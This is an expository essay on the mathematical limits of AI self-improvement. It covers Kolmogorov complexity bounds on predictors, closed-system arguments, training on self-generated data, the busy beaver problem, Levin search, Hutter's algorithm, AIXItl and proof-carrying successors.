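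Chaitin thinks that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt axioms on the basis of evidence, as physicists do. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers that has extensive numerical support. An agent that did the same could prove more about its successors, but a false axiom could again lead it to prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

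## Whether a stronger successor must be more complex

An agent may be limited in which successors it can build, as well as in what it can prove about them. The argument for the first limit is that a program that can learn to predict a wide range of sequences must be complex, and a program that receives no new information cannot produce anything much more complex than itself. Both premises are true when stated carefully, but they do not imply that an isolated agent cannot improve itself.

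### Learning to predict a sequence

Legg's proofs are about prediction. A predictor is a program that, given any finite string of bits, outputs a guess at the next bit and halts. It learns an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes when it guesses each bit from the earlier ones. It can take as long as it needs over each guess, and nobody has to be able to tell when it has made its last mistake.

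The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it bit by bit forever. The complexity K(p) of a predictor p is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. We say a predictor has power n if it learns every sequence of complexity at most n bits.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it after about 500,000 mistakes. High power is harder to achieve because the predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

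### Each predictor fails on a simple sequence

For every predictor p, we can construct a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program runs p on the bits printed so far, prints the opposite of p's guess, and repeats. If p always guesses 0, the program prints 1111…. If p guesses 0 at first and then always guesses the last bit again, the program prints 101010….

The program that prints the opposite sequence consists of p and a fixed amount of extra code, say c bits. So the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. If p has power n, the complexity of its opposite sequence must be greater than n, since p would otherwise learn it. Therefore

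K(p) > n − c.

If c is 100, a predictor of power 10,000 has a complexity of more than 9,900 bits. It also follows that no computable predictor learns every sequence that a program can print. Solomonoff induction learns them all by weighing every program that fits the data and favouring the shorter ones, but no program can carry it out.

Random guesses do not help. We can estimate by simulation how likely p is to guess 0 or 1 for each bit and print the less likely value, so p is right little more than half the time. Legg adds that the bound also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a bit adds almost no computing time.

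### A predictor of nearly minimal size

A predictor of power n needs only slightly more than n bits. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print an infinite sequence. Legg's predictor contains h, and after seeing k bits it does the following:

1. Run all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed at least k + 1 bits.
2. Discard those whose first k bits differ from the data.
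3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order and guess its next bit. If none remain, guess 0.

Once k is large enough, no program that eventually stops printing reaches k + 1 bits, so the h programs in step 1 are exactly those that print forever. Programs that print a different sequence eventually disagree with the data, so the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Without h, the predictor could not tell when to stop waiting for another program.

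Since h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it takes up to n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 10,000, the total is about 10,028 bits. If the rest of the code takes 1,000 bits, the simplest predictor of power 10,000 has a complexity between 9,900 and 11,028 bits.

### Only very slow sequences need complex predictors

Legg also constructs, for each n, a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor with the fewest mistakes so far, among those shorter than n bits, predicts. Every step therefore adds a mistake to the predictor that had the fewest, so every such predictor makes infinitely many mistakes. The complexity of the sequence is only slightly more than n.

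Such sequences take an extremely long time to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first k bits in fewer than 2^k steps, for all large enough k. After seeing k bits, it runs every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit. After 20 bits, this means running about two million programs for about two million steps each. The predictor's code stays the same length however complex the sequence is.

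The same method works with any faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^k). A sequence that exceeds the 2^k limit at its 300th bit takes more than 10^90 steps to reach that bit. Legg's bound therefore has little bearing on sequences that a real process could generate.

### What a theory can prove about predictors

For every theory T, there is a number m such that T cannot prove "p has power n" for any n above m and any specific program p. The proof follows that of Chaitin's theorem, but here the program s searches for a proof that some p has power 20,000, then runs the first such p it finds. s needs the same 11,000 bits of code as before and at most 23 bits for the number 20,000, so it has at most 11,023 bits. If s found such a p, it would make the same guesses as p, which is impossible because a predictor of power 20,000 has a complexity of more than 19,900 bits.

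Legg states the theorem for consistent theories, though his proof assumes that everything T proves is true. As with Chaitin's theorem, consistency is sufficient if T includes enough arithmetic (here, Peano arithmetic). If T proved the claim about p, it would also prove that p's opposite sequence has a complexity below 20,000 and defeats p, so T would be inconsistent.

Legg concludes that we cannot discover very powerful predictors mathematically, and extends this to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions earn rewards. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. T can prove that at least one program on a finite list is a predictor of power 20,000, but cannot prove which one. The list contains the versions of Legg's predictor with every possible value of h. If we add the correct value of h as an axiom, T can prove which program it is, but the axiom takes about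 20,000 bits.

### What an isolated agent can build

Suppose that an agent is a deterministic program p that receives no input. If p halts and outputs a successor q, then p is itself a description of q, so q cannot be much more complex than p. If p produces an endless series of successors, we can describe the one in position i by giving p and the number i:

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(i) + c.

A machine can output a machine more complex than itself, although the bound is sometimes overstated as ruling this out. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines have a complexity no greater than the first machine's. Some machine in the series must therefore be more complex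 than the first, and the machine just before the earliest of these has built something more complex than itself.

McCabe accepts this and points out that the general bound still holds. Even if each copy is slightly more complex than the last, a long series can add only a little complexity, because the first machine and the model number together determine every later machine, and even the number 1,000,000,000,000 takes at most 52 bits. Yampolskiy reports a similar result by Matt Mahoney for programs that improve themselves, where complexity grows at most as the logarithm of the number of rewrites, and takes it to mean that such programs can gain very little knowledge.

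We can combine this with Legg's bound. Suppose that p has 10,000 bits and the constant in each bound is 100 bits. The trillionth successor has a complexity of at most 10,152 bits, so the first trillion successors all have a power below 10,252. To reach a power of 20,000, the agent would need more than 2^9,700 successors, and the position in the series of the successor with that power would have to supply the missing information.

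An agent below this ceiling can still improve a great deal. For example, its 10,000 bits might include the correct h for n = 8,000, even though its current predictor always guesses 0. It could then write a successor of power 8,000 without new information.

### Endless improvement below the ceiling

An isolated agent can keep improving forever. For any predictor p, let its opposite sequence be the one on which p always guesses wrong. Let q guess the bits of this sequence for as long as they match the data, and use p's guesses after the first mismatch. Then q learns everything that p learns, and also the opposite sequence. If T can prove that p halts on every string, it can prove all of this about q. Repeating the construction gives an endless series of predictors, each provably better than the last. The i-th predictor needs only about log₂ i more bits than the first. Each improvement is tiny,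 since it adds a single sequence, but the series refutes the claim that isolated agents cannot improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about self-improving AI, gave a more general reply in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He accepts that the complexity of a closed deterministic system cannot increase. For example, a program might simulate 10^44 organisms, make them compete, and print the winner. However intricate the winner is, it is at most about as complex as the program, because the rules of the tournament determine who wins. A few million random changes to the organisms would raise their complexity enormously without making them any better.

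The argument against self-improvement also needs the premise that more complexity means more ability, which Yudkowsky rejects. He discusses a version based on the halting problem. A program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to some size must be about that size itself, but a larger program does not necessarily solve more cases. A program's size limits its ability, and most programs are far below that limit. Similarly, Legg's theorem requires a powerful predictor to be highly complex, but a complex predictor can still have little power.

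Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation develops and does science for trillions of years. By definition, the civilisation's discoveries add nothing to the 400 bits. The person who wrote the program is more complex than the civilisation but far less capable. The example depends on unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how short such a program could be, so it is weak evidence of what an isolated agent on a real computer could achieve.

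Yudkowsky also doesn't think that observation would help much with mathematics. With enough memory, a closed program could work through every observation it might make and its own reaction to each. A light in the sky that flashed the answers to halting problems would help an agent only if the agent already had reason to trust it. This argument again assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with limited time can learn mathematics from others, because checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one.

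Yudkowsky accepts one limit, which is that an isolated mind should not be able to work out the 100th "busy beaver" number. This is the largest number of steps that a 100-state Turing machine can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape.

### Whether better prediction needs more complexity

A Twitter user called Anton made a similar argument about prediction, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and replies to. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. He claims that a more intelligent program must be more complex, and concludes that no program can output a program more intelligent than itself.

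Mistakes can also add complexity. A program that reasons well may be short, while one that reasons badly may make a different mistake in every situation, and a full description of its behaviour has to include them all. One commenter gives the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them can be longer than one that uses the equation for a parabola, but its predictions are worse.

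Other commenters read Anton as assuming that the first program is already the simplest one that achieves its accuracy, which makes the argument much stronger. In Legg's terms, if an isolated agent already has nearly the greatest power possible for its complexity, its successors cannot be much more powerful. But a first version written by people is unlikely to be that simple, so it would usually have room to improve.

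In Yampolskiy's informal version, which does not mention complexity, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent. This is true only if we ignore how long the work takes. If an agent needs a year to build a successor that can answer a question in a second, the agent cannot answer that question today.

### Learning from one's own output

A recent paper considers whether language models can improve by training on text they have generated. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that this is not enough by itself. If Q is the distribution of the current model's outputs and R that of its successor, training on samples from Q gives an expected loss of

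H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when the two are equal, so perfect training produces a copy of Q.

In practice, the samples are finite and the copy is worse. Suppose each generation adopts the frequencies in 100 samples from the previous one. On average, the probability that two random outputs differ then falls by 1% per generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

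Mixing in outside data can correct this. The current version of the paper drops an earlier claim that the share of outside data must stay above a fixed minimum. In a simple model without sampling error, the original error shrinks to zero if successive generations use shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it shrinks only to half its original size.

An independent test of success can take the place of outside data. Zenil and colleagues mention Go programs that generate all their own games, with the rules determining who wins, and theorem provers whose proofs a separate program checks. They count both as open to outside correction. But the rules of Go and a proof checker are short programs that an agent can contain from the start. An agent that uses them can therefore improve without any new information and still be closed in the sense of the complexity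 argument.

They also explain why more computing can help when the data stay the same. Suppose that a list of 1,024 digits contains a single 1, which is equally likely to be in any position. The list determines the position, which carries 10 bits of information. An agent with time to read only half the list gets 5.5 of those bits on average. With time to read the rest, it gets all 10 from the same list.

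Zenil and colleagues also tested whether language models behave like approximations of Solomonoff induction. Twenty-six versions of models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters predicted digits generated by simple programs. A mixture of predictors that gives 10% weight to a simple method based on digit frequencies can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that method. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture that gave the frequency method a smaller weight would.

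This is evidence against one account of how language models predict, but it does not show that systems containing them cannot improve. Zenil and colleagues say their main claim is narrower than a general impossibility theorem. They argue that self-improvement needs a process that proposes explicit models, such as programs or equations, and tests them independently. They consider recent systems such as Fable and Astra better, though still limited, candidates for self-improvement because these systems no longer rely on statistical prediction alone.

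### Gains with and without new information

The closed-system bound applies only to improvements that need information the agent does not already have:

| Improvement | New information needed |
|---|---|
| Compute the same outputs faster | None |
| Search further for moves or proofs, with a fixed test of success | None, apart from a few bits if someone sets a new limit |
| Draw more conclusions from stored data | None |
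| Learn the result of a coin toss in another room | 1 bit |
| Raise power from 10,000 to 20,000, starting from the simplest predictor of power 10,000 | About 10,000 bits |

Gains that need no new information can still run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed being run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and eventually further passes would change nothing. This limit comes from the optimiser's method, and a different method might find further speedups.

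Whether learning from new data counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney reserves "recursive self-improvement" for processes that use only information available at the start. He counts using computers to design faster computers, but not machine learning or human education. Under this definition, the bound covers all recursive self-improvement, but not an agent that reads books or runs experiments.

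McCabe considers the issue moot because any real device receives enormously complex input. This is a good answer if the agent needs facts about its surroundings, such as the result of the coin toss. It is less convincing for power in Legg's sense, because an agent could record a billion bits of camera noise and become far more complex without learning which programs print forever.

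## How the difficulty grows with the number of candidates

An agent that has built a better successor may still want to know whether another program would have been even better. Showing that q beats p takes one comparison, but showing that q is the best of N candidates takes N − 1, and a single overlooked rival can make the claim false.

There are 2^(n+1) − 1 possible rival programs of at most n bits. The table assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

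| Maximum length n | Candidates | Time to run each for a million steps | Bits needed to state how many halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,047 | 2 seconds | 11 |
| 20 bits | 2,097,151 | 35 minutes | 21 |
| 40 bits | 2,199,023,255,551 | 70 years | 41 |

### Time under a step limit

If the score counts only what a program does within t steps, an agent can test N candidates in N × t steps for each task. This finite calculation settles which candidate is best. If the agent tests every program up to a given length, each extra bit doubles the time. At 1,000 programs per second, testing all programs of up to 60 bits would take 73 million years. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits in the same time. An agent can keep N small by considering only a fixed number of proposals.

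Running every candidate takes N × t computation. An agent can avoid running them all if it finds an argument that covers many candidates at once, such as the earlier proof that "print 1" is unbeatable.

### Information about which programs halt

Without a step limit, the agent also needs to know which candidates run forever. Recording whether each of N programs halts takes N bits, but about log₂ N bits are enough, because an agent that knows how many of the programs halt can find out which ones by the method behind Chaitin's halting axiom. The count is a number from 0 to N, so for all programs of up to 40 bits it takes 41 bits instead of 2.2 trillion.

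This also reduces the number of questions an agent would have to ask a device that answers every halting question. Comparing q with p on the four tasks took eight questions, one for each run. But whether at least k of these runs halt is itself a halting question, about a program that does all eight runs in parallel and stops when k of them have halted. The number of runs that halt has nine possible values, from 0 to 8, so four yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. For 1,000 candidates there are 4,000 runs, and 12 questions are enough.

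If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, no program can compute, for every N, how many of the first N halt. If one could, we could subtract the count for N − 1 from the count for N. The difference would be 1 if program N halts and 0 if it does not, so we could solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

### Axioms

The axioms that an agent needs for a proof of optimality can also grow with n. Let b be the program that runs longest among all programs of at most n bits that eventually halt. Suppose that a sound theory T with basic arithmetic proves this about b. We can then do the following:

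1. Run b until it halts, and let B be the number of steps.
2. Run every program of at most n bits for B steps. Any program that is still running will never halt, because no halting program of this length runs longer than b.
3. List the outputs of the programs that halted, and let x be the first string that is not on the list.

T can verify this calculation, so it proves that no program of at most n bits outputs x, that is, K(x) > n. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove any such statement once n reaches a constant L that depends on T, so n must be less than L. With the earlier figure of L = 11,000, T cannot prove which program of at most n bits runs longest for any n ≥ 11,000.

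Steps 2 and 3 work with any number at least as large as B, so T cannot prove even an upper bound on how long these programs run before halting. This affects the earlier gates that run each candidate for a million steps. For candidates of up to n bits, some time limit is long enough that any run still unfinished will never finish, and a gate with that limit could classify all of them correctly. But for large enough n, T cannot prove that any particular limit is long enough.

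An axiom that names b would supply the missing fact. It takes about n bits, like Chaitin's halting axiom, so doubling the number of candidates adds about one bit.

A program's size limits how large the machines can be for which it solves the halting problem, and programs probably fall far short of that limit. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he would be shocked if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

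### Which scores this covers

The argument applies to any score for which a proof that b is the best program of up to n bits would let T prove that none of those programs outputs a specific string. Two such scores are the time a program runs before halting and the number it outputs. For the output score, if T proves that b outputs m and that no program of up to n bits outputs a larger number, then T also proves that none of them outputs m + 1, which means that K(m + 1) > n.

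With a length limit of 20,000 bits, this second score has a best program, but if L = 11,000, T cannot prove which one it is. The same is true if a program that outputs m scores 1 − 1/(m + 1), because this score ranks programs in the same order. For all these scores, T can still prove which of two halting programs is better, since it only has to verify two finite runs.

The argument does not cover scores with a step limit. It also does not cover the score with four tasks, because an agent can recognise the maximum of that score no matter how many rivals there are.

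For such scores, the number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty. The earlier list of p, q and s is hard to rank because of one open search, while an infinite list can have an obvious best candidate.

### The busy beaver problem

The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how hard it is to find the best program for the first of these scores. The candidates are Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of zeros. If a machine halts, its score is the number of steps it takes. S(n) is the highest score of any machine with n states.

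A machine's table has 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. An entry either stops the machine or gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. That makes 4n + 1 options for each entry and (4n + 1)^(2n) possible machines.

| States | Possible machines | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
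| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 59,604,644,775,390,625 | Unknown |

Specifying a five-state machine takes about 44 bits, and specifying a six-state machine takes about 56. The largest class with a proven winner is therefore only slightly larger than the class in the last row of the first table.

### How the five-state champion was proved optimal

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. A computer that performs a billion steps per second can run it to the end in a twentieth of a second, and that run proves that it beats the 1983 record of 134,467 steps. The proof that no other five-state machine beats it took until 2024.

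*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof. The group first reduced the list of machines from 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789 by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reached it.

For example, if the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine entries. There are 21^9, or about 794 billion, ways to fill in those entries, and one short argument shows that none of these machines halts. The group also skipped duplicates that differ only in the names of their states. Nobody could know the length of the reduced list in advance, because it depends on which machines halt. Blanchard and colleagues point out that finding this length is as hard as finding S(5).

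Running every machine on the list for 47,176,870 steps would take the same computer at most 100 days. It was harder to prove that the machines still running would never halt. The group wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises some kinds of endless behaviour, but no decider works for every machine.

Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations (state, tape and head position) that contains the starting configuration but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. For example, suppose a machine writes 1 and moves right whenever it reads 0, and halts if it reads 1. A suitable set contains every configuration in which the head is on a 0 and all the cells to its right are also 0. The machine starts in this set and each step keeps it there, so it never reads a 1.

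The deciders left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating the same pattern forever only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is a whole paper proving that another one never halts. The machine-checked version of that proof has almost 7,000 lines.

In a proof of this kind, one forgotten machine could be the real winner. Allen Brady, who published his proof for four states in 1983, settled the last cases by reading long printouts until he was satisfied that none of the machines would stop. For five states, a contributor known as mxdys put both the list and the deciders into Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Coq generates the list and verifies the answer for each machine, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file containing the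 theorem and its definitions. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that in July 2026 contributors also completed a version in Lean, the language in which Moser and colleagues checked their theorems.

### What blocks six states

With six states, the reduced list has about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that 608 were unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, down from 1,064 at the end of July. The last ones will probably be solved more slowly, because some depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve.

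The best-known example is a machine called Antihydra. Its behaviour follows a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. If a number x is even, the next one is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next one is (3x − 1)/2:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

Antihydra halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Only two of the first eight numbers are odd. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, the machine never halts. Blanchard and colleagues give an estimate that treats the sequence as random and puts the chance of the machine ever halting at less than 1 in 10^224,394,394.

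But the sequence is not random, and nobody has a proof. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a similar sequence always reaches 1. Blanchard and colleagues also mention that poor probabilistic models can make halting look certain for a machine that provably never halts. For another six-state machine, the estimate is a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of running forever, which gives little guidance.

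Understanding how a machine works may not settle whether it halts. A system based on Google's Gemini model found rules that describe many steps at once for 11 six-state machines, and proved the rules in Lean. But it is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts, according to the Russian news article *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026).

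Even machines that halt may run for too long to simulate. Let 10↑↑k be a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 = 10^(10^10). The six-state record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that even the much lower record from 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. Finding the score of such a machine requires a proof about how it behaves, and one of the unsolved machines may run even longer before it halts.

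Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they mention that similar predictions have failed. Radó called the four-state case hopeless in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that even an endlessly growing civilisation might never agree on a busy beaver number beyond the 15th or perhaps the 20th.

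### Machines beyond the reach of set theory

Some larger machines correspond to well-known problems. A machine with 25 states searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps.

A hard problem may still have a proof. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpoge has published a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis. If the proof is correct, that machine never halts, and mathematicians do not need to follow Chaitin's suggestion to adopt the hypothesis as an axiom.

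For some machines, however, standard set theory cannot prove either that they halt or that they run forever. An example is the earlier search for a contradiction, built as a Turing machine that halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZF. Suppose that this machine has n states and that ZF proves S(n) = m for some number m. ZF could then also prove that the machine never halts, because it is still running after m steps. This would be a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem if ZF is consistent. As with the longest-running program, the argument needs only an upper bound on S(n). bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* uses this argument for any machine that runs forever without a proof that it does.

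The smallest known machine of this kind has become much smaller:

| Date | States | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit example in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). Their machine searches for a counterexample to a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published his proof that the statement is independent. The later machines search directly for a contradiction in set theory. The dates come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which relies partly on reports by the machines' builders. For the 215-state machine, the wiki links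 to a file that Rocq (formerly Coq) can check.

Friedman stated the result precisely in a comment on Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. With the current record of 215, set theory cannot prove S(n) = m for any n ≥ 215 and any number m. The axiom of choice makes no difference, so this holds for both ZF and ZFC.

The limit could be far below 215, which is only the size of the smallest machine anyone has built. We know only that it is at least 6, because the five-state proof uses methods available in ZF. Aaronson conjectures that set theory already fails at 20 states and Peano arithmetic at 10. His survey also lists as an open question how many extra bits of information one needs to compute S(n + 1) from S(n).

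A 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits to write down, because each of its 430 entries has 861 options. So set theory cannot prove which machine runs longest in a class whose members take only about 4,200 bits each. An agent would need stronger axioms to do so. Peano arithmetic plus one true axiom giving the value of S(215) would be enough. But that axiom would also let the agent prove that ZF is consistent, so it is much stronger than any axiom of Peano arithmetic.

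### Levin's universal search

An agent can search through all programs without first proving which one is best. Three general methods have theorems saying that they do nearly as well as every program in some class:

| Method | Which programs it competes with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | All programs that find an answer and pass a test | About 2^l times as long as a program of l bits |
| Hutter's algorithm | All programs with a proof that they are correct and run within a certain time | 5 times that time, plus terms that can be enormous |
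| AIXItl | All policies of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action and come with a short enough proof | About 2^l × t steps per action, plus a search for proofs |

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, applies to problems where a program can check a proposed answer, such as finding a divisor of a large number. Like the Gödel machine's proof searcher, it gives a program of l bits about 2^(−l) of the total time. If a program of l bits takes t steps to find and check an answer, the search succeeds within 2^l × t steps, up to a small constant factor.

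For a 40-bit program that takes a million steps, Levin search takes about as long as the exhaustive test in the last row of the first table, but it does not require the program's length or running time in advance. As with the proof searcher, the factor of 2^l stays the same for harder versions of the problem.

An agent could use Levin search to find a program that completes all four tasks, because running a program on each task is enough to test it. It could not use Levin search to find a program and confirm that the program is the shortest one for a given output, because no test can confirm this in every case. Levin search is therefore optimal for finding answers that the agent can check.

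### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm, which avoids Blum's speed-up theorem by considering only provably correct programs, is for an agent that has a correct but slow program and wants to compute the same outputs faster. For any input x, it runs three processes at once:

1. The first process uses 10% of the time to go through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that a program always gives the same output as the original and that another program computes a valid limit on its running time.
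2. The second process uses 10% of the time to compute these limits for x, and keeps track of the program with the lowest limit so far.
3. The third process uses 80% of the time to run that program on x. It stops the program after 1 step, then starts the current best program again with 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until one of them finishes.

The starts and restarts take at most about four times as long as a single uninterrupted run. Since the third process has only 80% of the time, the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5. The total time is at most

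5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven limit on the running time of any program with a suitable proof, and s(x) is the time needed to compute that limit. The numbers c and d depend on the program and its proof but not on x.

On large enough inputs, the algorithm is nearly as fast as every program in its class, but those inputs may be far larger than any that occur in practice. The value of d grows exponentially with the length of the program and of its time limit, and c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, the first process may have to go through more than 10^300 texts before finding it. Until then, the agent has to use another program, such as the slow one it started with.

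The algorithm uses the best program it has found so far and keeps looking, so it never has to prove that a particular program is the fastest. Its optimality theorem applies to the whole search, and one proof covers every program the search might find. The agent can therefore know that its method is nearly optimal without knowing whether its current program is.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. Its designer chooses three limits: the length l of a policy in bits, the time t a policy can use for each action, and the length k of a proof.

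Before it acts, AIXItl searches all texts of up to k bits for proofs that a policy never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's prior. It keeps the policies that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. At each turn, it runs each one for up to t steps. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a policy could win every time by giving a huge estimate. An estimate can still be too low. For example, a policy that always estimates 0 is easy to prove valid if rewards are never negative, but it has no influence as long as another policy gives a higher estimate.

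Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimate is always at least as high as that of every policy within the three limits. This is weaker than a guarantee of more reward, because an excellent policy is excluded if the shortest proof about its estimates has more than k bits, and an estimate may be far below the reward that the policy would actually earn.

Each action takes about 2^l × t steps. With l = 40 and t = 1,000,000, AIXItl could need up to 70 years per action on the computer from the first table. The search for proofs takes on the order of k² × 2^k steps before the first action, so a limit of 1,000 bits on the proofs would again mean going through more than 10^300 texts. Raising any of the limits adds competitors, which makes the guarantee stronger. But one more bit for the policies doubles the time per action, and one more bit for the proofs doubles the time before the agent can act.

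## Guarantees available for restricted problems

An agent that gives up some generality can get guarantees that are unavailable for arbitrary programs and scores. It can limit how long candidates run, accept only successors that come with a proof, write its successors in a weaker programming language, or stay within a fixed amount of memory. It can also give up certainty and measure its successors' performance instead.

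### A finite list and a time limit

No searcher that always halts can reliably find improvements on the unbounded score J, but Moser and colleagues show that one can do so for the bounded score J_T. In the simplest version, the only task is to output 1 on input 0 within T steps. Their searcher considers at most B proposals and allows E steps for producing each one. It receives p and the code of the enumerator that lists the proposals, and does the following:

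1. Run p on input 0 for up to T steps to find J_T(p).
2. Run the enumerator for up to E steps to get the next proposal. If it takes longer, skip this proposal.
3. Run the proposal on input 0 for up to T steps. If its bounded score is higher than p's, return it and stop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to B proposals. If none scores higher than p, report that there is no improvement.

This searcher always halts, and everything it returns has a higher bounded score than p. It also finds an improvement whenever the first B proposals contain one, as long as the enumerator produces each of them in time.

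The search takes at most T + B × (E + T) steps, not counting the overhead of simulating other programs. If B is 1,000 proposals and T and E are each a million steps, the maximum is 2,001,000,000 steps, which takes about two seconds at a billion steps per second. With four tasks instead of one, the maximum is 5,004,000,000 steps. These limits are the same whether the search looks for the first improvement or the best proposal on the list.

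The limits can be constants or any other values the searcher can compute beforehand, such as 1,000 steps for each bit of p.

The self-referential candidate q no longer causes a mistake. As with the earlier gate that ran candidates for a million steps, q has to run the searcher first, so it cannot finish within T steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly does not return it.

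However, the guarantee covers only J_T. The searcher still fails to identify q as an improvement on J, and Moser and colleagues prove that a series of accepted updates can raise J_T at every step while J falls.

### Interactive environments

If the score is an expected reward, the searcher needs the conditions listed earlier, including a cap on the agent's computation at each turn. The number of turns must also be finite. If the agent exceeds its cap on a turn, the searcher assumes a default action.

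Under these conditions, the searcher can calculate the exact score by following every possible series of observations. The cost grows quickly with the number of turns. The table shows the cost for one agent with four possible observations per turn and a cap of 1,000 steps:

| Turns | Situations in which the agent has to act | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349,525 | 0.35 seconds |
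| 20 | 367 billion | 4 days |
| 30 | 384 quadrillion | 12,000 years |

The probabilities and rewards have to be rational so that the searcher can compare scores exactly. With arbitrary computable real numbers, two scores could match to a million digits and still not be equal. In that case, an agent could calculate both scores to within 0.001 and accept q only if its calculated score was at least 0.01 higher than p's. This guarantees that q's true score is at least 0.008 higher, but the agent would reject many smaller improvements.

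### Successors that carry a proof

The proof-based gate described earlier needs no time limit, and it leaves the proposer to find the proofs. The agent has to trust the axioms and the checker but not the proposer, because an invalid proof fails the check whatever its source. The proposer can therefore be a person, a much larger program or a random process.

Some successors are easy to prove safe because of how they are built. Suppose again that p completes tasks 0 and 1, and that q completes task 0 and searches for the odd number on each of the other three. Let r run p and q side by side on each task and output 1 as soon as either does. Then r completes every task that p or q completes, so J(r) is 4 if the number exists and 2 if it does not. The agent can prove that r is at least as good as p without knowing anything about the search.

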